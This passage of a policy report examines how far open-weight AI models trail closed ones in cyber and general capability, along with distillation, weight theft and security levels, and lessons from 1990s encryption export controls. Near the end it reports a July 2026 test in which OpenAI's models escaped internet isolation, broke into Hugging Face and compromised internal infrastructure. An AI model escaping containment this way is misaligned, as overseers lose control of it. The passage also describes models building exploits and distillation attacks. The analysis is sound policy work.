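| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | All fields combined | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |

### Why the figures differ

How far V4 Pro appears to trail American models depends heavily on the tests used. By DeepSeek's own published results, it was about as capable as American models only two months older. CAISI found that it did well on widely used public tests and worse on private ones. It scored 90 per cent on a public set of graduate-level science questions, against 96 per cent for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites programs in another language, it scored 44 per cent, against 78 per cent for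 GPT-5.5. CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance, so it could not have selected them afterwards to make DeepSeek look bad.

Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, and Epoch AI thinks open developers may do this more than closed ones, which would make its own estimate of the gap too low. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also says private tests might exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to protect their questions, and some hosts may serve a degraded version. That can't explain CAISI's results, because CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own cloud servers.

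The evaluators also measure the lag from different dates. Suppose a closed model comes out in January, a better one overtakes it in March, and in June an open model matches the first but not the second. UK AISI and CAISI would count five months, from January to June. Epoch would count three, from March to June, because until March the world's leading model was no better than the open one. Five months is the more useful figure for an export control, since that is how long only closed models had the January model's abilities. Epoch's averaging lengthens its estimate, though, because it includes days long after the latest open release, when the lag has had time to grow.

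CAISI compares American models with Chinese ones rather than closed models with open ones. The AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models, according to NIST, the standards agency that houses it. This makes little difference for now because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but it would matter if a Chinese company kept its best model private.

Estimates of the trend also differ. UK AISI found that the gap in cyber skills was narrowing. In the open-model newsletter *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) interpret CAISI's chart for V4 Pro as showing a widening gap. Epoch's average gap rose from three months to four. With so few leading models to compare, one strong release could change any of these trends.

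### Kimi K3 and the newest closed models

In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, whose developer, Moonshot AI, planned to publish the weights by the end of that month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) doesn't give the lag in months, but it shows how far ahead the newest closed models were.

The ExploitBench test scores how powerful an attack a model can build from each of 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. The leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, while Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker hijack the target. The leading models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average,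 and Kimi K3 achieved it for none.

The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 step 17 and the leading American models step 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and averages can mislead because an attacker may need only one success. If the true success rate is one in ten, 20 independent attempts would give about an 88 per cent chance of at least one success. Failed attempts on a real network might alert the defenders, but the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

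These results undermine the claim in Tech Times' *AI Export Controls Fail Their First Real Test* (2026) that GLM-5.2 had "matched or approached" leading American models on the cyber abilities that led Commerce to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In CAISI's July tests, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April, scored 57.2 per cent. The claim may still hold for the particular security flaws described in Amazon's report, which Anthropic said weaker models could also find. But the open models were much further behind at building powerful attacks from flaws than at finding them.

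### The case for protecting the newest abilities

Supporters of a weights control can accept the objection and reply that the newest abilities are the ones worth delaying. UK AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. Anthropic tried to use that time in April 2026, when its Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview for defensive work.

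The lag may also be longer after a large advance. UK AISI warned that its estimate of 4 to 7 months does not predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, as high as a closed model only 3.4 months older, while Fable 5 already scored 60. That 3.4-month lag was a poor basis for predicting how long open models would take to match Fable 5.

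This reply shows that there is something to protect, at least in cyber, but not that an export licence protects it. Mythos Preview's weights stayed private because Anthropic wanted them private. A licence requirement adds protection only where the developer would otherwise have sent the weights somewhere less secure. Officials can therefore use the lag to estimate how long a control could matter, but not how often it would.

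Safeguards also complicate the comparison. The American evaluators switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, such as classifiers, to measure the models' full capabilities. That is the right comparison for stolen or exported weights, because whoever holds them can remove such protections. But a criminal with an ordinary account faces a closed model that refuses, and may already get more help from a weaker open one. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to develop attacks.

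The open models are also cheap to use. UK AISI estimated that a long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Price won't stop many people from using a capability once the weights are public.

The lag in a particular dangerous skill can be much longer than the four-month average, and exploit development looks like an example. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of about seven months in a harmless skill, reasoning about how to assemble IKEA furniture from photographs. But the lag can also be shorter than average. By CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 lagged less in cyber skills than it did overall, and on one set of competition mathematics problems it scored 97.8 per cent, compared with 95.0 for Mythos Preview.

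The Bureau of Industry and Security had used help with biological and chemical weapons as its main example of the danger, but none of these evaluations measures how many months open models lag behind closed ones in providing such help. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions and recorded how often it answered and in how much detail, but did not check whether the answers were correct. Officials therefore have little evidence for estimating how long a control on closed weights could delay help with a biological weapon.

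### Whether chip controls can lengthen the lag

Developers of open models need advanced chips, which governments can control. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that well-designed controls on chips and other chokepoints "delay and degrade" China's ability to train and use frontier AI. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) agrees that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but notes that DeepSeek has still developed highly competitive open models through more efficient methods.

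Epoch AI's estimates fit both accounts. Moonshot trained an earlier model, Kimi K2.5, with about 5.8×10^24 operations. Epoch puts GPT-5 at about 6.6×10^25, though it calls that figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it on the capabilities index, with about an eleventh of the computing by these estimates. A follower can evidently reach a known level with much less computing than the leader used, partly through better methods and perhaps partly through distillation.

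Chip controls may still have lengthened the lag. Nobody can observe how quickly Chinese companies would have caught up if they had had unlimited chips, so the short lag doesn't prove that the controls failed. But this is mainly an argument for controlling chips. If chip controls work, they also make a control on closed weights more useful, because the closed models' abilities stay exclusive for longer.

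### Whether open developers will keep publishing

A company that has built a valuable model may prefer to sell access to it rather than publish its weights. Meta and Alibaba had both published the weights of earlier models, but Epoch's data list Meta's Muse Spark and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, both from spring 2026, as available only through an API. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August, it offered the model through its own services first and promised the weights in two weeks, according to SemiAnalysis.

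A two-week wait makes little difference to a lag of several months. One company's decision to stop publishing weights also helps little if its rivals carry on, because a single strong open model is enough to end the protection. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai would all have to hold back, and they compete with each other for users. The Chinese government is better placed to make them do so.

China's government has sent mixed signals about open weights. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for both encouraging open source and ensuring "security and controllability". Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that China wants both and has not decided how to balance them. The same month, the Financial Times reported that China's commerce ministry had asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (now Z.ai) whether and how they could stop foreign users from downloading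 weights, according to Il Foglio's *Now it is China that wants to restrict the West’s access* (2026).

In October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, lists the reported criteria for large models:

- at least 10^26 operations of computing
- at least two trillion parameters
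- a place among the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards

The first is the figure BIS used in the diffusion rule. Kimi K2.5 falls far below it if Epoch's estimate is right, so the leaderboard test might matter more for open models, provided that meeting one criterion is enough. The controls would not cover access through APIs and websites, and they would reportedly exempt weights that companies had already published.

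How much this would slow open release depends on whether officials can refuse clearance, which remains unclear. A ministry spokesperson said open-source technologies would get immediate clearance once the developer filed. If clearance is automatic, the weights will still end up online. But if officials can refuse it, Beijing could lengthen the open-weight lag far more than an American licence for closed weights could. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the proposal as Beijing signalling that it can cut off the supply, though it isn't doing so now. The consultation ran until 15 November 2026, four days before the United States deleted its own control on weights.

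### Why Washington left published weights alone

American officials had considered restricting open weights before the diffusion rule. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI asked the Commerce Department to study the question. In July 2024, the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reported too little evidence to justify restrictions at the time, but declined to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government monitor open models and prepare to act if the risks grew. NTIA considered the relevant risk to be the marginal one, meaning the danger that open weights add beyond what people can already do with closed models and other technology.

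BIS took much the same position six months later when it exempted published weights. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, had questioned how the United States could restrict the movement of software, especially open-source software. Just Security argued that export controls on open models would force developers to check who their users were, which would destroy open access while doing little to reduce foreign risks.

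The exemption made sense while open models added little danger, but from the start it limited what the control on closed weights could do. By Epoch's measure, the best open models around that time trailed closed ones by about three months on average. Even a perfectly enforced control would therefore have kept many abilities exclusive to closed models for only a few months.

### Whether controlling only closed weights rewards open release

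Under the diffusion rule, a developer could avoid the licence requirement and the costly security conditions by publishing its weights. That seems to reward the riskier choice, though probably only weakly for OpenAI or Anthropic, because publishing would have meant giving up their exclusive product, and the rule already let them sell API access without a licence. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (October 2026) notes that the leading American labs don't open even their older models, partly because they fear distillation.

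The incentive would have been stronger for a company that makes its money by letting customers run its models on their own machines, because it would have needed a licence for many of those private transfers. The rising threshold would have added another incentive, since a developer with two similar closed models could have published one and, depending on the matching figure, freed the other from the control. BIS never enforced the rule, so there is no record of anyone acting on either incentive.

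Orders like the one to Anthropic could also increase customers' demand for open models, even if no American developer publishes more of them, because no provider can change or withdraw an open model. UK AISI counts this among the benefits of open models.

Some American politicians and officials have responded by considering restrictions on Chinese open models. Lawfare describes a push to make companies liable for hosting them, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad limits on open models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. It describes a narrower response of procurement bans, support for American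 open models, and technical defences by companies such as Anthropic.

These measures could reduce American dependence on Chinese models, but they would do little against proliferation. A hostile group abroad doesn't need an American cloud company to host a model it can download. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, and that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. After publication, the main chokepoint left is hardware, and running a model takes far less hardware than training one.

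The Manhattan Institute proposes checking models before publication instead. American labs would get antitrust protection so that they could cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation. The institute admits that the range of suitable models is narrow, since they would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to release. An evaluator who found a dangerous ability could hold back an American model, but a Chinese company could still publish one with the same ability.

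## Can a rival get the capability by copying a model's answers or stealing its weights?

A rival that doesn't want to wait for an open release can try to copy a closed model or steal its weights. To copy it, the rival trains its own model on the closed model's answers, which is called distillation. This requires a good model to start from and usually produces only a partial copy. Stealing the weights gives the rival everything the model can do. An export licence for weights prevents neither, although it can make theft harder by limiting how many places hold a copy and setting standards for guarding each copy.

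### How distillation works

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the model that learns from it the student. The student's developer sends the teacher prompts, such as programming problems, and records the answers. The developer discards bad answers, for instance code that fails when run, and then trains the student to give the remaining answers to the same prompts.

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. At each position t, it computes a probability for every token v in its vocabulary and then picks one. Call the teacher's probabilities p_t(v) and the student's q_t(v). If the developer can see all the teacher's probabilities, it can train the student to match them by minimising:

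L_full = Σ_t Σ_v p_t(v) × log( p_t(v) / q_t(v) )

This is zero when the two models agree completely. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean popularised training on full probabilities in their 2015 paper *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. If the developer has only the teacher's text, it knows which token y_t the teacher picked at each position but not the alternatives, so it minimises:

L_text = −Σ_t log q_t(y_t)

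Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives Canberra a probability of 0.90, Sydney 0.06 and Melbourne 0.04, while the student gives them 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. With the full probabilities, the loss at this position is 0.38, and training moves the student's probability for Sydney down towards 0.06. With text alone, the developer sees only one word. That word is probably "Canberra", which gives a loss of 0.69. Training on it makes Canberra more likely but doesn't show how likely Sydney should be. The developer could estimate that by asking the same question many times, but this would cost more.

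A rival usually gets only text from a closed model because that is what providers sell. Some APIs also return probabilities for a few likely tokens. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that they could use such probabilities to recover the weights of one layer, the final one, from two small OpenAI models for under $20. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response.

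The teacher can also score the student's repeated attempts at a problem, and training then reinforces whatever led to high scores. This way, the student can find solutions that the teacher never wrote.

### Which abilities transfer

Early imitations looked better than they were. In March 2023, Stanford researchers built Alpaca for under $600 by training a small open model on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model. Others soon claimed to have nearly matched ChatGPT with the same method. Later that year, Gudibande and colleagues tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. Human raters judged about 70 per cent of their imitation models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, imitation training closed little of the gap between the starting models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training examples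 covered heavily. The imitations had learned ChatGPT's confident style more than its knowledge. The researchers concluded that a better starting model would help more than extra imitation data.

Distillation worked much better once the answers included long chains of reasoning. In January 2025, DeepSeek published its R1 model along with six smaller models, which it had trained using only the text of about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions. The table gives DeepSeek's own scores, in per cent, for three of the smaller models. It also includes a model that is the same size as the largest of the three but learned by trial and error, without R1's answers.

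| Model | Weights | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 671 billion | 79.8 | 71.5 |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 |
| Qwen trained by trial and error | 32 billion | 47.0 | 55.0 |

The 32-billion model has less than a twentieth of R1's weights, but it came close to R1's mathematics score. It also did far better than the model that learned to reason by trial and error. Skill in science transferred less well. The smallest student scored only slightly above the 25 per cent that guessing earns on the four-choice science test. A plausible reason is that a worked solution can teach a method, but a small model has little room for facts. DeepSeek said that going beyond the best existing models would still need more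 powerful starting models and larger-scale trial-and-error training.

The starting model matters because distillation often brings out skills the model already has. In another 2025 paper, *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples from one of Google's Gemini models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, and the model's AIME 2024 score rose from 26.7 to 50.0 per cent. A thousand examples can't contain much mathematics, so Qwen must have learned most of what it needed earlier.

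None of these experiments measured help with weapons or cyberattacks, the abilities that export controls are meant to contain. Safeguards on a closed model also limit what a rival can copy directly, because a model that refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen gives the rival no answer to train on. But general programming skill carries over to attacks on software, and no provider can refuse all programming questions.

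### The accusations of 2026

In a memo to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American laboratories, Taipei Times (2026) reported. OpenAI said it had traced some of the activity to accounts associated with DeepSeek employees. DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the memo, according to The News International.

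Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that three Chinese developers had made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The company attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax and Moonshot mainly wanted to copy Claude's ability to code and use software tools. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers and write out step-by-step reasoning, both useful for training a model to reason.

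Volume is a poor guide to effect. DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges are less than one per cent of the total, but they are 150 times the number of examples in *s1*. A rival can also change targets quickly. By Anthropic's account, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

The US government repeated the charge in an April memo from Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science and technology policy. He said such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). The Chinese embassy called this "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling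 Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

In a joint advisory on 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said distillation formed "the core" of the strategy of DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They alleged that Moonshot had distilled 18 American models, including Fable 5. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies said Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice but did not direct it.

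China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the allegations were groundless and that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation. It threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. Writing in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) add in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the advisory offered no evidence.

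### What outsiders can confirm

Chinese documents confirm that Chinese developers train models on the answers of American models. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* carries a Reuters review of more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures and government records. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and built 10,750 examples to train a large Qwen model. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training data for smaller models. Chinese military researchers had also trained systems on American models' outputs, according to an earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

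These records describe projects far smaller than the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported, so they can't confirm or refute that figure. Anthropic attributed the campaigns itself, using network and payment data that outsiders can't see. It said other companies had seen the same actors in some cases, and the September advisory broadly matches its account. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and supports export controls, so an independent check of its data would be useful. China's charge of a double standard is fair about distillation in general, but it doesn't address the claim about fraudulent accounts.

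How much distillation helped is harder to establish than whether it happened. A US official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. DeepSeek's table shows that a student model can gain a great deal from a teacher model's reasoning, but DeepSeek's students were small. To settle the question for a frontier model, a developer would have to train it twice, with and without the American models' answers, and nobody outside the companies can do that.

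Kimi K3 is some evidence that distillation has limits. Because of the June shutdown, Moonshot could have had only a few weeks of access to Fable 5 before the White House accused it of training on Fable's answers. If the accusation is right, Moonshot still got a model far behind the leading American ones at turning browser flaws into attacks. Moonshot may have had too little time to collect the relevant answers, or Fable's safeguards may have blocked them. Either would be a reason to think a closed model's most dangerous skills are harder to copy than its general ability.

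### Law and company defences

Distillation is not illegal in itself, and companies often distil their own large models into cheaper ones. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using model outputs to train competing models, but breaking those terms is mainly a breach of contract. An American company would struggle to enforce the contract against a developer in Beijing that had signed up under a false name.

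An export licence for weights doesn't cover copying a model's answers, because the weights never move. Treating access to a model as an export, as Commerce did in June 2026, would at least cover it. But the accounts Anthropic described already broke its rules, which barred sales of Claude in China and to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. A licence requirement would add legal penalties, but Anthropic would still have to work out who its customers are.

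Members of Congress have concentrated on punishing developers that copy American models. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, proposed in April 2026 by Representative Bill Huizenga, would have the government identify Chinese and Russian organisations that improperly extract capabilities from these models. Officials would then consider putting them on the Entity List or sanctioning them under a 1977 emergency-powers law, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. The House China committee also wanted the Commerce Department to treat such extraction as industrial espionage.

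The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill without objection, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026). The report says critics object to the bill's heavy reliance on violations of terms of service, which are private contracts that a company can rewrite at any time. They would prefer a definition that combines deliberate account fraud with systematic extraction. They also want the government to publish a summary of its evidence for each accusation, since it might otherwise rely on the word of the accused company's competitor.

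Those changes seem sensible, because a definition based on fraud would cover the conduct Anthropic described but not a university training a small model on a few thousand answers. The bill had still not become law in mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged Congress to pass it to buy time for safer development. Another bill, introduced on 22 October, would have the standards agency NIST define distillation attacks and publish voluntary advice on preventing them, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

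Sanctions could deter a company that wants foreign customers or investors. They would be less likely to deter one that already can't buy the best American chips and sells mostly at home. They also come after the student model has been trained, when its developer may have already published the weights.

Providers can act sooner. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about suspected distillation in spring 2026. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, estimated that new measures had cut the amount of data distillers collected by about 90 to 99 per cent, mostly by restricting access to Claude's reasoning. Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts and said its system wrongly flags fewer than one in a thousand legitimate uses, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.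 Anthropic said Z.ai had tried to distil Claude while developing GLM-5.3. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters.

The reduction is Anthropic's own estimate, and it may not be enough. One per cent of MiniMax's alleged 13 million exchanges is 130,000, close to the number Anthropic says DeepSeek collected. A rival can also switch to another provider, which is why Anthropic asked other American companies to adopt similar defences, as Zhou notes. If they do, and if distillation is the main reason Chinese models have kept up, the open-weight lag should grow in 2027.

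### What a distiller still needs

Collecting answers costs much less than training a frontier model. If the 16 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would total 32 billion tokens and cost $480,000 at an assumed price of $15 per million. Training a model with 400 billion weights on those tokens would take 6 × (4×10^11) × (3.2×10^10), or about 7.7×10^22 operations. A hundred H100s running at a third of full speed could do that in under a month.

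But the rival needs a model to start from, and by the same arithmetic, those hundred chips would take about 90 years to train it on 40 trillion tokens. Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls because extraction at scale requires advanced chips. This argument holds for training the starting model and for trial-and-error training, in which the student model has to generate huge numbers of attempts. It is much less convincing for training on the collected answers, which a company could do with a small fraction of the chips it already has. A rival can also avoid training the starting model by using someone else's open-weight model.

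Congress may tighten the supply of chips further. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach three bills to the annual defence package. The bills would restrict sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

Distillation also takes skill. Someone has to choose prompts that reveal the wanted ability, filter out wrong answers and keep the student model from losing other skills. Reuters found Chinese companies building software to automate this work and hiring specialists to prepare the material. A well-run AI company could manage this, but a terrorist group could more easily download whatever model the company publishes.

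### Theft and the five security levels

Thieves will ignore a licence requirement, but it can still affect the risk of theft through the conditions BIS attaches, such as the diffusion rule's standards for data centres, and through the number of sites that hold the weights. If each site has an independent 2 per cent chance of having the weights stolen in a year, the annual risk of at least one theft is 2 per cent with one site and about 18 per cent with ten. Halving the risk at each of the ten sites lowers the total to just under 10 per cent. A real thief would look for the weakest site, which may well be in the United States, where an export licence has no effect.

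The usual scale for rating weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo and colleagues. They identified 38 ways to attack a system that holds weights, from bribing an employee to exploiting an unknown software flaw. They also defined five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker that a developer at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker the developer can probably stop | Rough scale of the attack |
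|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A crime syndicate or an insider | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's cyber agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

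At the higher levels, attackers also have resources that money alone can't quickly buy, such as a state's access to communications networks. Nevo and colleagues recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems, giving fewer people access, and hardening the interfaces through which people use the models. They judged that developers could not yet reach level 5 and would probably need the national security community's help to do so.

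RAND's scale may already overstate how secure defenders are, because RAND set its figures before AI models could carry out long attacks by themselves. UK AISI estimated that a long attack on a simulated network using GLM-5.2 costs $46, so a level 2 budget of $10,000 would pay for more than 200 attempts. Real networks have defenders, but an attacker with a small budget can now try far more often than in 2024.

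### How secure frontier weights are now

The public evidence on how well developers protect their weights comes mostly from their own stated targets. In February 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended security roughly at RAND's level 2 for models that could give significant help with mass-casualty weapons. Anthropic adopted a stricter standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It described more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems holding the weights. The standard was meant to protect against criminal groups, corporate spies and most employees, but not sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. This suggests a target close to level 3, with a gap on insiders. Neither document is an outside measurement of security, and a company can fall short of its own standard.

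Known breaches suggest that insiders and trusted partners deserve at least as much attention as hackers. Meta gave approved researchers access to its first LLaMA model in February 2023, and the weights were on a public forum about a week later. In January 2024, the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a version of one of its models. Licensing both kinds of recipient might not have prevented these leaks, because they happened after lawful transfers. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, took confidential files about the company's AI chips and data-centre software, though not model weights, and a jury convicted him of economic espionage in January 2026.

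Developers' own models have become another concern. Hansen recounts that during a test in July 2026, OpenAI's models got past controls meant to cut them off from the internet and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI says they also compromised parts of its internal research infrastructure. Isolation is also one of the main protections for weights, and here it failed to contain models that started inside. This doesn't show that an outsider could have taken OpenAI's weights.

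So a state probably has a fair chance of stealing a frontier model if it makes the theft a priority. Export conditions on foreign sites would do little to prevent this while the developer's main systems at home are below level 4. They would do more against criminals, who are more likely to take the easiest copy they can find.

### What a thief still needs

A stolen model takes far less hardware than a distilled one because the thief doesn't have to train it. One copy of a model with 400 billion weights can run on about a dozen H100s. Serving millions of people would take thousands of chips, but a small team planning a cyberattack would only need to run the model for itself.

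If even a dozen chips are too many, the thief can distil the stolen model into a smaller one. They can do this much more efficiently than a customer could through an API, because they have the stolen model's full output probabilities. Once they have removed the safeguards, the model also won't refuse their prompts.

A state that steals a model's weights has good reason to keep them secret, because publishing them would give its own rivals the model and might reveal how it broke in. Theft by a state could therefore give one more country a dangerous capability without making it public, whereas a criminal might sell the weights to any buyer.

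## Have export controls on information that is easy to copy worked before?

In the 1990s the United States required a licence to export strong encryption software, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Like model weights, this software was easy to copy. The requirement kept strong encryption out of many mass-market products sold abroad for several years. It did much less to stop people who went looking for it, and the government gave up most of the control in January 2000.

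### Encryption as a munition

Until late 1996, the State Department treated nearly all encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it under the Arms Export Control Act. Americans could still use any encryption within the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the department did not have to consider whether foreign companies already sold equivalent products, and no court could review its decision to put an item on the munitions list. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, advised on licences.

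The main limit was on key length. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. The State Department generally allowed exports of commercial products with 40-bit keys. A machine that tests a billion keys a second would try every 40-bit key in about 18 minutes. It would need 2.3 years for a 56-bit key, the length used in the US government's own Data Encryption Standard (DES), and about 10^22 years for a 128-bit key.

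President Clinton moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department in late 1996. Companies could then export 56-bit products if they promised to build a key recovery system within two years, which would give the authorities access to a spare key. Clinton also determined that encryption exports could harm national security even where foreign companies sold comparable products. BIS took the opposite view of model weights in 2025, letting its threshold for control rise with the best open model.

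Commerce dropped the key recovery promise for 56-bit products in 1998. From 14 January 2000, companies could export encryption of any key length to non-government customers after a technical review, except to embargoed destinations. Retail products could go to foreign governments too. Some exports still required a license, but Commerce denied only nine of 1,094 applications in the 2000 fiscal year, according to the *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) from the Bureau of Export Administration (later renamed BIS).

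### What the controls achieved

American companies sold weaker products abroad than they could have built. German banks, for example, could not get strong encryption in the Netscape and Microsoft browsers. The controls probably had some effect at home too, since companies said that developing separate domestic and foreign versions was impractical. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) summarises a 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA. The study found that the controls may have discouraged American companies from improving the security of general-purpose software, but that American software still dominated world markets.

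The Bureau of Export Administration thought export controls on cryptography could be very effective because a core group of companies supplied much of the world's cryptography. But the Bureau was not a neutral judge, since it wrote this in an analysis that the law required for keeping the controls. *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a history of the period, describes the controls as increasingly ineffective by the early 1990s at preventing the spread of cryptography.

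These two views can be reconciled. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their browser, so a licensing office could influence which encryption they use by dealing with a few large companies. But someone who wanted strong encryption badly enough could find it elsewhere.

### What wore them down

By May 1999, Hoffman and colleagues had found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 of them used algorithms stronger than DES. The survey was partly funded by an industry group, Americans for Computer Privacy. It also counted products, which doesn't show how many people used them. Still, some foreign companies clearly benefited from the controls. The German company Brokat started by offering banks stronger encryption than the American browsers did, and it took half of the European internet banking market. Other foreign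 companies advertised that American products came with red tape and weak encryption.

The internet made the rules look odd and hard to enforce. Commerce told Peter Junger, a law professor, that he could export a textbook chapter containing encryption code without a licence but would need one to post his encryption programs on his website, even though anyone abroad could have typed in code from a book. Philip Zimmermann, who wrote the email encryption program PGP, came under criminal investigation for publishing encryption software online. The Bureau of Export Administration admitted that controls were easier to enforce on proprietary encryption than on open-source encryption.

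Industry also had support in Congress. A House bill to relax the controls gained 258 co-sponsors, a majority of the chamber, though it never became law. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, describe the January 2000 rule as the result of a long struggle between the computer industry and the government, and say industry saw the rule as a victory. Foley (2019), in *Regulating Contested Reality*, gives more weight to public opinion and new technology in an account of the government's attempts to regulate encryption.

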